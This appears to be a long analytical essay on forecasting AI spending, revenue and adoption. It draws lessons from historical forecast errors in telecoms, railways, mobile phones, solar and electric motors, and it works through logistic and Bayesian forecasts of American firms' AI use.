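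Lucent Technologies' *Annual Report 2002* (2002) reports that customers had drawn $3.0 billion of loans by September 2001, of which Lucent expected to lose $2.1 billion. Its revenue fell 26% in the 2001 financial year and 42% in the next, 57% in total.

Lucent's $3.0 billion in customer loans was less than a tenth of its sales in its peak year, so most of the sales it later lost had gone to customers who paid with money raised elsewhere or from their own budgets. A supplier can therefore finance little of its own revenue and still lose more than half of it when its customers' other lenders withdraw. Nvidia argued in November 2025 that its investments in AI companies finance little of its revenue.

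### Railways in the 1840s

Between 1845 and 1847 the British Parliament authorised more than 8,000 miles of new railway, when the country had roughly 2,500 miles open. To win approval, promoters had to show that a line would be profitable. They counted the passengers and goods travelling by road along the route and assumed that a railway would multiply that traffic, because the first lines had done so.

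Forecasting railway traffic by counting travellers had worked in the 1830s, when promoters were connecting the largest cities. In the 1840s many new lines served smaller places or ran close to existing railways, and competing promoters could count the same travellers. Passenger numbers roughly doubled between 1845 and 1850, but the network grew about two and a half times, so receipts per mile fell. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value over the same period, and companies left around a third of the authorised mileage unbuilt.

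Odlyzko argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that railway investors had reliable figures showing that demand would fall short, but ignored them until the lines opened. The error lasted about five years, roughly the time it took to plan and build a railway.

Odlyzko's other work on railways gives a reason not to treat every boom as a mistake. The investment mania of the 1830s was just as speculative, but investors who held on earned reasonable returns.

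### Forecasts that were too low

The best-known low forecast is the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate, made for AT&T in the early 1980s, that 900,000 people would use mobile phones in 2000. The United States alone had about 109 million subscribers by the end of that year.

McKinsey's forecast of 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000 is hard to check because the report has never been public. *The Economist* described it in 1999 as a forecast for the whole world, but in many later versions it covers only the United States. The forecast was about 800 times too low if it covered the world and about 120 times too low if it covered the United States. According to *The Economist*, the consultants had listed the drawbacks of the phones of the day, which were heavy and expensive and had short battery life. They estimated demand for those phones and did not account for how phones would change.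 The United States alone passed 900,000 subscribers in 1987, so anyone following the numbers could have seen the error thirteen years before the target date.

In 2010 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected that the world would have 180 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. The Energy Watch Group, which campaigns for renewable energy, pointed out in 2015 that the world had already reached that level. By the end of 2024 the total was more than 1,800 gigawatts, over ten times the projection.

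The agency defends its scenarios by saying that they show what would follow from governments' existing and announced policies and are not predictions. That describes the documents fairly, but many readers used the scenarios as forecasts, and later editions continued to show yearly installations levelling off for most of the decade. Meanwhile, panel prices fell by roughly 90%, which made panels worth buying in places where the scenarios had assumed little demand.

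### Electric motors and the wait for benefits

Thomas Edison's company opened its first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. The economist Paul David traced how factories went on to adopt electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), written when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity.

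Factories first bought electricity for lighting. Many then replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the overhead shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Electric motors did not supply half of factory power until around 1920, and the economist Paul David credits them with about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth during the 1920s.

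A forecaster in 1900 who expected sales of electric motors to bring productivity gains soon would have been about twenty years early, and one who concluded from the missing gains that motors were useless would also have been wrong. People who defend AI spending often cite this case, but it was a success, and people seldom write histories of machines that failed. It shows that gains can follow a long delay, but not how likely they are in any given case.

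The Commerce Department used David's data in the same 1998 report to argue that the internet was spreading much faster. The report's chart shows the share of factory horsepower that came from motors, but the accompanying text described this as "80 percent of factories", which confuses how heavily factories used motors with how many had adopted them.

The report also popularized a comparison of how long technologies took to reach 50 million users: 38 years for radio, 13 for television and four for the internet. According to its notes, the radio and television figures cover the United States while the internet figure covers the world, and the internet's four years are counted from 1993, when the first widely used graphical web browser appeared. The network was by then more than twenty years old. Similar rankings now put ChatGPT first, and they too depend on which population is counted and when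 the count starts.

### Rules from the six cases

| Case | Signal that forecasters read | What it measured | What happened | How long the error lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet traffic | Doubling every 100 days | One carrier's network, mostly its capacity | Traffic doubled about once a year | About four years |
| Telecoms equipment | Fast-growing sales | Purchases made with loans and raised capital | Lucent's revenue fell 57% in two years | Two to three years |
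| Railways, 1840s | Road traffic, multiplied | Travellers whom several lines would share | Traffic doubled but receipts per mile fell | About five years |
| Mobile phones | Drawbacks of early handsets | Demand for the phones of the early 1980s | 109 million American subscribers by 2000 | About four years |
| Solar power | Current policies and costs | What would follow if little else changed | Ten times the projected capacity | Most of a decade |
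| Electric motors | Sales of motors | The purchase of a new power source | Large gains came in the 1920s | About twenty years |

Before using a growth rate, a forecaster should find out who first stated it, which network or company it described, and when the underlying data ended. The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days fails all three checks. A government or newspaper repeating a growth rate adds no evidence unless it measured the growth itself.

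The next step is to extend the growth rate and work out how much each person would have to use. Google's token total grew nearly sevenfold in the year to May 2026. Three more years at that rate would mean around 180 million tokens a month for every internet user, or more than one long coding task each per day. This check is weaker for AI than it was for the internet, because software agents could use that many tokens without anyone reading them. The supply of chips is a better limit. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 16 times larger after three years, while token use would be 343 times higher, so each unit of capacity would have to produce over 20 times as many tokens.

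When a new product grows quickly inside a large market, its growth rate applies only to its own share. The internet's growth rate, for example, applied only to its 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Similarly, the rapid growth of AI agents is a poor guide to AI use at the many firms that use a chatbot for an hour a week.

The low forecasts were wrong because they assumed the price and the product would stay the same. A forecaster who makes the same assumption about AI should at least run a second version in which the price keeps falling, and see whether new groups of buyers appear. Once actual numbers arrive, they should count for more than the forecast, since mobile phone subscriptions passed McKinsey's estimate within four years of the first American service.

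Finally, forecasters should forecast an industry's finances separately from the use of its product. Investors in fibre and railways lost a great deal of money while traffic on both kept growing. Forecasters can also use these cases to make a starting estimate of how fast AI will spread, though six famous examples are a biased sample because people remember the extreme errors.

### The telecoms boom and AI

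| Point of comparison | Telecoms, 1996–2001 | AI, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of use | No public traffic totals after 1995 | Anthropic's filed accounts, Google's token counts, payment records, a US survey every two weeks |
| Growth of capacity and use | Capacity up 500-fold and demand fourfold in four years | New computing capacity up about 2.5-fold a year; the two largest labs' revenue up about 3.2-fold in eight months |
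| Spare capacity | 2.7% of American fibre in use by 2002 | Short-term computing costs more than long contracts |
| Who paid | New carriers, with debt and share sales | The four largest cloud companies, about seven-eighths from operating cash; smaller ones mostly with debt |
| Suppliers' promises to customers | Lucent: $8.1 billion, about a fifth of peak yearly sales | Nvidia: perhaps $150 billion, about a third of yearly sales at the latest pace |
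| Life of the equipment | Decades for fibre | Three to six years for chips |

The largest difference is that outsiders can now check some of the figures. A false growth rate for internet traffic persisted for four years in the 1990s because nobody outside the carriers could check it. In 2026, outsiders could compare Anthropic's reported run rate with its filed sales within a few months. They still can't do that for OpenAI, and Google's token total covers only Google, as UUNET's figure covered only UUNET.

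Internet carriers faced a real shortage in 1997, and the building that followed produced the glut that left fibre idle in 2001. Computing was scarce in autumn 2026, which is reassuring about the present. But a shortage shows only that earlier investment was too low for current demand, not that the orders placed during the shortage are the right size.

Forecasters could most easily repeat the internet mistake with the growth rate of the two labs' revenue. The labs' combined revenue would grow about 55-fold in two years at the 65% quarterly rate of early 2026, but less than 6-fold at the 24% rate of the three months to October. Investors made this kind of error when they planned fibre networks in 1998 using growth rates from 1996, and a company that ordered data centres based on the early-2026 rate would make it too.

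Nvidia's promises to its customers look larger than Lucent's relative to sales, although the $150 billion figure is only an inference. Nvidia can absorb losses much more easily because it earns large profits, whereas Lucent used up $2.2 billion of cash in the last quarter of 2000 alone. The greater danger for Nvidia is that customers funded by others will stop buying, which caused most of the damage at Lucent.

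A financial collapse would probably slow the spread of AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the spread of the internet. Households and firms were already paying for internet access every month, and the bankrupt carriers' fibre remained usable, so new owners could sell capacity on it cheaply for years. Many AI users pay nothing, so if investors stopped funding the labs, the labs would have to limit free use or fill it with advertising. Bankrupt companies' chips would also be cheap, but they last only a few years. The labs' paying customers would have the most reason to stay.

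## How spending and use should change estimates of future AI capability

A financial collapse would quickly reduce free use of AI. It would take longer to affect what AI can do, because labs gain capability largely by buying computing capacity, which takes years to build.

### Investment as a cause and as evidence

Spending can bring a capability closer by funding the computing that trains better models. It can also be evidence of what the spender believes about future models. These effects need separate estimates because who paid matters only for the second.

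Chips train the same model whether subscribers, shareholders or Nvidia paid for them, so an investor-funded order can shorten a capability timeline even though it is almost no evidence of how many firms use AI. But a timeline that assumes computing will grow 2.5-fold a year already includes most of the orders behind that growth, so only orders beyond that pace should shorten it. When chip makers have sold out, a new order may also just take chips from another buyer. That can still affect capability because a lab trains on its own share of the world's chips. If a frontier lab gets chips that would otherwise have been used to select advertisements, the timeline shortens although Nvidia's sales stay the same.

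How strongly an investment should change a forecast of AI capability depends heavily on who is investing. A venture fund that has seen a lab's unreleased models and risks its own money provides some evidence about those models. A chip maker provides less, because it gets much of its money back as sales. Most investors also react to model releases and test scores that the forecaster has already seen, so counting both the scores and the investment that followed would count the same evidence twice. An ordinary funding round therefore deserves a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1.

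End-user revenue is evidence that today's models do work worth paying for. It also helps fund later computing, directly and by persuading investors to continue. Epoch AI expects investors to fund growth in steps of perhaps tenfold, checking the returns on each before funding the next, because overestimating the returns on a thousandfold increase would be ruinous. If so, what users pay in 2026 will affect the data centres that companies order in 2027 and the models they train around 2029.

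### Lead times

Epoch AI defines lead time as the gap between planning a project to build a new model and deploying the model. Lead time grows with a lab's spending on computing, because larger projects require slower kinds of construction.

| What the lab has to do | Its spending on computing | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
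| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold rise in computing adds about a year to a project's lead time. OpenAI then had roughly $15 billion worth of computing, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moved the date to about 2035. Going from $15 billion to a trillion is less than two tenfold steps, so the last project would take only about two years longer than the first. The total delay is longer because investors wait for results from each round of building before they fund the next.

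The estimate is uncertain. The same article also uses eight months per tenfold rise and describes four as plausible. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years, and governments could speed up projects they considered urgent. Epoch AI expected growth in computing to slow soon, but its later data show no clear slowdown yet.

Suppose lenders and shareholders stopped funding new projects in January 2027. Chip makers would probably report weaker orders within two or three quarters. Companies would still finish many of the data centres under construction, and chips already sold would take another quarter or two to install. Labs could also move computing from other work into training. Epoch AI thought this could keep the computing used for training growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if growth in total computing slowed.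 Models released in 2027 and much of 2028 would then be about as capable as they would have been with continued funding, and would start to fall behind that level in late 2028 or 2029. A forecaster who expects a capability in 2027 should therefore barely change the date, while one who expects it in 2031 should push it back by most of the delay caused by the funding stop.

### If investors stopped paying

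A simple formula gives the size of the delay. Let S be yearly spending on computing before the stop, U the part that users' payments support, and g the factor by which both grow each year. After the stop, spending starts again from U. It returns to its old level after t years, when U × gᵗ = S, so:

delay = log(S/U) ÷ log(g)

If S is three times U and g is 2.5, the delay is log(3) ÷ log(2.5), or 1.2 years. The ratio of 3 is illustrative, but chip designers did receive about three dollars in early 2026 for each dollar that customers paid for generative AI. The factor of 2.5 is Epoch AI's growth rate for new capacity, which is a better measure here than growth in dollars because each year's chips do more per dollar.

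Each assumption could fail, and the table shows the effect of changing one at a time.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending falls all the way to U | Large technology companies keep building from their other profits, so spending falls by only a quarter | 0.3 years |
| Better models come only from more computing | Better software also makes each chip 2.5 times as productive every year, whatever happens to funding | 0.6 years |
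| Chip prices stay the same | Chip makers cut prices by a third to keep selling | 0.8 years |
| Labs can spend all that users pay on computing | They spend 58 cents of each dollar, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026 | 1.8 years |
| Users' spending keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | It doubles each year | 2.6 years, for an amount of computing that had been three years away |
| The same | It grows 1.5-fold a year | 6.5 years, for the same amount |

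The growth rate matters most. It would probably fall after a stop, because labs with less computing would release weaker models and earn less from them. Slower growth delays distant capabilities more than near ones, so a single number cannot describe the delay.

Two of the other assumptions partly offset this. Chips bought before the stop keep working. In the basic example, if owners retired no chips, the world's stock of computing would be about seven months behind schedule after one year and about eleven months behind after two years. Software would probably also keep improving. In most simulations behind the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, most progress comes from software. But software research needs computing for experiments, so it would slow down too, and the 0.6 years in the table is probably too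 low.

Labs could also change how they use their remaining computing power. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay from spring 2025, predicts that in a bear market investors would demand profits, and labs would move staff and money from research to products. Its example is an AI that does AI research, which it expects to earn nothing until it produces something far more powerful. This argument has become less convincing because programming tools turned out to be the labs' best-selling product. A lab under pressure to make money would probably keep improving its coding agents, which are also a large part of what an automated researcher would need.

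One commenter on the essay expected Google and xAI to survive on their own money, OpenAI and Anthropic to turn to Microsoft and Amazon for funding, and the American and Chinese governments to pay if private companies no longer could. This would make S/U much smaller than 3. But a government would need time to organise the funding, and the project would still face the same construction delays.

It seems reasonable to expect a complete stop in late 2026 to delay capabilities forecast for around 2030 by one to three years. A partial stop, in which the largest technology companies kept building, would probably delay them by less than a year.

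### Extrapolating revenue

Some forecasters skip computing and use revenue itself to estimate when AI will reach a given level. They reason that if customers pay AI companies as much as they now pay workers, AI must be doing the workers' jobs. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published by Epoch AI, worked out a threshold for remote work, meaning jobs that people can do from home:

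- Wages are about 60% of American output, and remote jobs account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year.
- The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide.
- Most countries have fewer remote jobs, so Erdil lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

Erdil extrapolated Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes accounts every quarter and sells to the whole industry. If that revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years, or 2032 to 2033.

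Erdil thought this was too early. Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was slowing, but a straight-line extrapolation would put the date centuries away. Internet companies' growth also slowed. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s to reach $800 billion in 2000, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since. Erdil therefore assumed that AI's growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling of revenue, and gave a median of about 20 years for the automation of remote work, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

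Erdil reached a similar date by estimating how much computing AI would need. If AI systems need at least as much computing as the brains of the people they replace, they will need about 10²⁵ operations a second to match everyone in the world. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹. If chips keep improving at the current pace, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the human total in 20 years.

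Nvidia's later sales fit the faster path better than the straight line. Revenue in the latest quarter was 103% higher than a year earlier, reaching an annualised $463 billion or so. Annualised revenue therefore rose by about $59 billion a quarter on average, three times the rate that Erdil saw. If revenue kept growing at that 103% annual rate, it would reach $20 trillion in about 5.3 years, in early 2032, as early as in Erdil's simple extrapolation. If growth slowed by 30% with each doubling, it would take 14 to 16 years, until the early 2040s.

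AI Futures tried the same exercise in December 2025 with the revenue of frontier AI companies. Starting from about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the whole world economy, by the end of 2031. AI Futures gave this result some weight but preferred to extrapolate the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. A reader commenting on the post asked why it trusted revenue less, since companies can't easily game it. Eli Lifland, a co-author, answered that the result depends on whose revenue one extrapolates, since OpenAI's and Nvidia's give different dates. He added that growth usually slows as companies get larger, and that extrapolating from past start-ups would give the answer "never", because none has grown to the size of the world economy.

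With late-2026 figures, the choice of company matters less than the choice of months.

| Revenue series | Latest yearly rate | Growth a year | Reaches $20 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | $463 billion | 2.0-fold | 2032 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, at the pace of August to October 2026 | $130 billion | 2.4-fold | 2032 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, at the pace of early 2026 | $130 billion | 7.4-fold | 2029 |

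The revenue threshold is as uncertain as the growth rate. If AI could do all remote work for a tenth of what people charge, and competition kept prices that low, customers might pay only $2 trillion for it. The two labs' combined revenue would reach that level in early 2030 if it kept growing at its autumn pace. Revenue can also lag capability by years while firms reorganise. Extending the labs' revenue therefore gives a rough date for when AI will have spread through remote work, though AI could become capable of that work earlier. Nvidia's revenue tends to give too early a date, because investors pay for chips ahead of use.

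Another commenter in the same thread noted that most successful start-ups slow down after a brief spurt, and suggested watching for AI companies whose revenue still more than doubles each year at around $100 billion. This is a more useful test, and the two labs together have now passed it, since even their slower autumn pace is 2.4-fold a year. The commenter thought companies selling AI to end users were the best ones to watch, and their revenue does avoid most of the bias in Nvidia's.

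Erdil's timeline has since shortened somewhat. In November 2026 Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Patel (2026), who hosted the debate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. Erdil's 2025 median implied about 2045 for remote work alone, so the shift may be more than five years.

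Erdil and Kokotajlo say their main disagreement is over a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI research so much that progress speeds up enormously without more chips. In 2025 Erdil gave about a 10% chance that progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the next decade without much more computing power. His main objection then was that research depends on experiments and real-world data as well as clever ideas. In the debate, Erdil put the chance of the singularity at 10% to 20% over just three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

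The weight to give spending data depends on this disagreement. If Kokotajlo is right, labs may already have most of the computing they need, and a funding stop in 2028 would cause little delay. If Erdil is right, rapid progress depends on chips, factories and data growing together, which customers or investors must pay for year after year. A forecaster who is unsure should run the funding-stop calculation for both cases and average the results, weighted by how likely each case seems.

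### Better models or wider use

In August 2026 You and Bye asked whether AI revenue grows because models get better or because more people use existing ones. In their example, GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year, then ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised the company's annualised revenue to $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye think coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold in late 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If so, their revenue growth may also slow, unless models cross another threshold, such as handling large projects or general office work.

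A dollar from a bank that has just bought its first chatbot subscriptions buys as much computing as a dollar from a programmer paying for the newest model. Revenue growth from wider use therefore still helps finance later models, but it is not evidence that models are improving.

Part of the growth is easy to attribute. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the two labs' combined run rate rose about 4.3-fold, while the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 25%, or 1.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, new firms account for a little over a fifth of the growth. The calculation is crude, because the labs also sell to individuals and to firms abroad. The rest came from existing users spending more, either because models improved or because they found more uses for models they already had. Several observations could help to distinguish the two:

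| Observation | If models are getting better | If use is spreading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When customers' use speeds up | For old and new customers at once, soon after a release | At a similar time after each customer bought |
| Revenue between releases | Flattens | Keeps rising |
| Which models earn the money | The newest | Older and cheaper ones hold or gain share |
| New spending by existing customers | On tasks the old models failed | On the same tasks in more departments |

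The ChatGPT Enterprise records come closest to testing the first row. They suggest that better models were the main source of growth, although longer answers would have had the same effect. OpenAI's flat revenue after the poorly received GPT-6.2 also fits this explanation, but the evidence is weaker because some customers moved to rivals. As evidence against it, Ramp's customers moved some of their use to cheaper models between August and September 2026.

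The link between revenue and computing is less clear. In 2025 Erdil estimated that the industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent chip, and that this figure had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, although models had improved enormously. Dividing Azhar's figure of $110 billion for revenue by the 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents probably running at the end of 2025 gives $7,000 to $9,000. The true figure is a little higher, because the chip count includes China but the revenue figure leaves it out. Revenue per chip does seem to have stayed flat for the industry as a whole. Anthropic is an exception, since by the third quarter of 2026 it earned more than four times as much per dollar of computing as in early 2025. A better model or a smaller share of computing going to training could explain this.

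Better models probably account for more of 2026's growth than wider use does, mostly because spending on coding rose so sharply. The two labs' combined revenue in August 2027 will be a useful check. You and Bye expect that if it passes $300 billion a year by then, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving. At the autumn pace, it would be about $266 billion, just short. If it falls well short although new models score much higher on tests, this would suggest that demand for AI is levelling off and that users will pay for less of the next round of computing.

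### Share prices and interest rates

Market prices also reflect investors' beliefs, and some forecasters treat them as predictions of when advanced AI will arrive. A share price combines the chance of each outcome with what the company would earn from it. *Finance and AI Timelines* compared three valuations from 2025: $260 billion for OpenAI, $61.5 billion for Anthropic and $32 billion for Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that promised no product except superintelligence. The start-up's valuation would imply about a 0.3% chance of success if success were worth $10 trillion to its owners, but about 3% if it were worth $1 trillion, so forecasters can't work out the chance from the price alone.

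The essay concluded that investors expected AI to matter about as much as the search engine, and that OpenAI's high valuation was a bet on its consumer brand. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses, had a higher revenue run rate than OpenAI. Investors misjudged which AI products would sell within two years, and they have had much less practice at predicting superintelligence.

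Interest rates avoid some of this difficulty because they don't depend on which company wins. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) considers AI powerful enough either to speed up economic growth dramatically or to threaten human survival. People who expect to become much richer, or to die, have less reason to save. They would lend less, and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) would rise. In the blog post on which they based the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They argued that investors were either right to consider such AI unlikely within those decades or badly underestimating it.

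A simplified calculation shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose a bond pays out in 30 years, and investors see a probability p that AI will by then have made them so rich, or so dead, that the payment is worth almost nothing to them. They would pay only 1 − p of the old price, which raises the yearly return by:

−ln(1 − p) ÷ 30

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a probability of 50% the return rises by 2.3 percentage points, but for 20% it rises by only 0.7. Government deficits, tariffs and central banks can easily move long-term rates by that much. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors did not think transformative AI was close to certain, but weak evidence that they gave it less than a 20% chance.

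The theory also has gaps. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". An extra dollar matters less to someone who already owns plenty of everything on sale. But if AI led to new goods, such as treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them. Workers who expected AI to take their jobs while others got rich might also save more.

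Bond markets have so far not fit the simple theory that expecting faster growth from AI raises interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term American yields tended to fall around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. The usual interpretation is that investors lowered their expectations of growth. Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that this is the whole explanation. Releases might also have made investors less certain about the future, which encourages saving, or led them to expect that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. Long-run real rates have risen in recent years, but Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found that news about AI does not explain the increase. Since good news about AI can apparently move yields in either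 direction, forecasters should adjust their capability timelines very little when interest rates change.

### How far a market crash should move a timeline

A crash in AI shares should shift a capability timeline only as much as the cause of the crash justifies, plus any delay from lost funding. Shares could crash because China restricted exports of rare earths, because a large company left the industry, or because tests showed that making models larger no longer improved them. Only the last would be direct evidence about capability, and a forecaster who had already seen those tests should not count the crash as further evidence about capability.

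Forecasters should adjust their estimates only modestly after a crash whose cause is not yet known. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is stalling, and that the chance of a crash within a year is 25% if progress is stalling and 15% if it isn't. After a crash, the forecaster's estimate of the chance of a stall should rise to 29%. If the cause turns out to have nothing to do with AI's abilities, the estimate should return to 20%.

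A crash would still affect funding whatever its cause, but the size of the effect depends on how much money the labs lose, not on how far shares fall. Anthropic keeps the $93.5 billion it raised in November 2026 even if its share price halves, although its next round would be harder to raise. A forecaster who would add a year to a timeline after an unexplained crash should also be willing to take off about a year after an equally surprising rise. If that seems unreasonable, they should probably not add the year either.

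## A worked forecast of how far AI use will spread

The forecast below is for the share of American firms using AI in any business function at the end of 2027, as measured by the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey. It will be checked against the survey's estimate for the two weeks ending December 26, 2027, which the Bureau is currently scheduled to publish on January 13, 2028.

The latest estimate in Kent Applied's table is 25.0%, for the two weeks ending November 1, 2026. Willison notes that new figures come out every other Thursday, so another was due on December 3.

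### A starting estimate from an S-shaped curve

New products often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining non-users become harder to win over. The usual model of this is the logistic curve:

A(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the share of firms using AI at time t, L is the ceiling (the share that will ever use it), k is the growth rate, and t₀ is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The curve results when adoption grows at rate k multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled. At 25% adoption, that fraction is 75% if the ceiling is 100% and 37.5% if the ceiling is 40%.

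For any chosen ceiling L, the formula can be rewritten as a straight line, ln(A ÷ (L − A)) = k(t − t₀), so ordinary least squares can find k and t₀. The fits below use the 24 surveys from November 16, 2025 to October 4, 2026, in which the rate rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. They leave out the older surveys, which asked a narrower question, and the two surveys since the Bureau replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The typical miss is the root-mean-square gap between the curve and the 24 observations.

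| Ceiling | Midpoint | Typical miss, points | End of 2027 | End of 2027, fitted to the last 12 surveys only | End of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | September 2025 | 0.60 | 28% | 29% | 30% |
| 40% | April 2026 | 0.51 | 32% | 35% | 39% |
| 60% | June 2027 | 0.47 | 35% | 39% | 54% |
| 80% | May 2028 | 0.46 | 36% | 41% | 64% |
| 100% | February 2029 | 0.45 | 37% | 42% | 72% |

With a 60% ceiling, the growth rate k is 0.60 a year. December 26, 2027 is 0.53 years after the midpoint, so the forecast is 60 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.60 × 0.53)), or about 35%. A straight line through the same 24 surveys rises 8 points a year and gives 34%.

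The choice of ceiling has a moderate effect on the forecast for 2027 and a very large one on the forecast for 2030. The data barely help to choose it, since ceilings of 40% and 100% differ by only 0.06 points in how closely they fit. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) that early data reveal the growth rate but not the ceiling, because growth has not yet slowed. They construct curves with ceilings ten times apart that are identical until the lowest one starts to flatten. They also describe a paper from July 2020 that predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

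*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. The Census figures have the opposite effect because growth sped up over the summer. If the ceiling were fitted too, it would come out at 100%, the highest possible, because that fits a few hundredths of a point better. The forecaster therefore has to choose the ceiling from other evidence.

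The best argument for a low ceiling on AI adoption comes from the information sector, which includes software and media companies. In May 2026 the Census Bureau found that 39.7% of the sector's firms used AI, a share that had not changed significantly since December, and that about 42% expected to be using it within six months. If adoption levels off near 40% in one of the sectors most eager to use AI, the national ceiling would probably not be higher. But firms with at least 250 workers had already passed 40% by October and were still climbing, and more than half of the businesses in Ramp's payment records were paying for AI.

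The national figure mostly reflects very small firms. Fewer than 20% of firms with one to four employees used AI in the spring, and use among firms with fewer than 20 workers had not changed significantly since December. By early October, AI use among these smallest firms averaged 23.3% over six surveys. Growth had reached the firms that had held down the national rate, which favours the faster fits in the table.

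The measured rate cannot exceed about 86% while 13.9% of businesses answer that they do not know whether they use AI, a figure reported by IBTimes UK. A ceiling of 60% seems a reasonable middle choice. The curve with that ceiling also gives 24.1% and 24.5% for the two surveys after the latest rewording, close to the 24.2% and 25.0% that the Bureau published.

Other data give very different growth rates. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted logistic curves to two series, which gave a k of 0.25 for McKinsey's surveys of companies and 0.13 for the share of job adverts on Indeed that mention AI. It set k at 0.85 for AI agents, on the expectation that they will spread faster than AI in general. With a starting share of 25% and a ceiling of 60%, these rates would put AI use among American firms at 29%, 27% and 39% respectively at the end of 2027. The McKinsey fit is poor, and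 the paper treats 0.25 as a lower bound.

The pace can also change without warning. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two joined lines to the older Census series and found that its growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. Poleg calls the date exploratory, but any forecast fitted to the data that summer would have been far too low a year later.

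The starting estimate is 37%, midway between the 35% and 39% that a 60% ceiling gives. It assumes that whatever has been driving adoption will continue.

### Updating between two explanations

Whether growth in AI use will continue depends partly on who is paying. The growth could be use-led, meaning most of the spending behind it comes from end users, or finance-led, meaning most of that spending comes from investors. If it is finance-led, cheap and free tools would become scarcer when investors grew cautious, and some firms would stop using AI or never start.

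A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If a fall in free use has a 60% chance under the finance-led explanation and a 20% chance under the use-led one, seeing it makes finance-led growth three times as likely, relative to its rival, as before. The arithmetic is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

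probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Even odds are 1 to 1. The table lists four illustrative observations, with invented but defensible chances for each. A ratio above 1 favours the use-led explanation. The table's last two columns show what happens when one ratio changes and the other three stay the same.

| Observation | Chance if use-led | Chance if finance-led | Ratio | Ratio varied | Probability of use-led |
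| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital expenditure rises | 88% | 80% | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.3 | 83% to 86% |
| Labs' net revenue rises | 80% | 40% | 2 | 1.3 to 3 | 77% to 89% |
| The adoption rate rises only a little | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1 | 77% to 87% |
| A lab raises prices and keeps its customers | 45% | 15% | 3 | 1 to 5 | 64% to 90% |

The four main ratios multiply to 1.1 × 2 × 0.8 × 3 = 5.3, which brings the odds to 5.3 to 1 in favour of use-led growth, a probability of 84%.

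Capital expenditure gets a ratio close to 1 because companies would keep building in either case. The ratio is slightly above 1 because a shortage of customers would make some managers delay.

Net revenue should get more weight, since most of it comes from customers' own money. Start-ups spending investors' money could also raise it in a finance-led boom. But if they supply 10% to 25% of sales, they cannot easily account for growth as large as 2026's, so a ratio of 2 seems fair. A forecaster who thinks their share is closer to half should use 1.3 or less.

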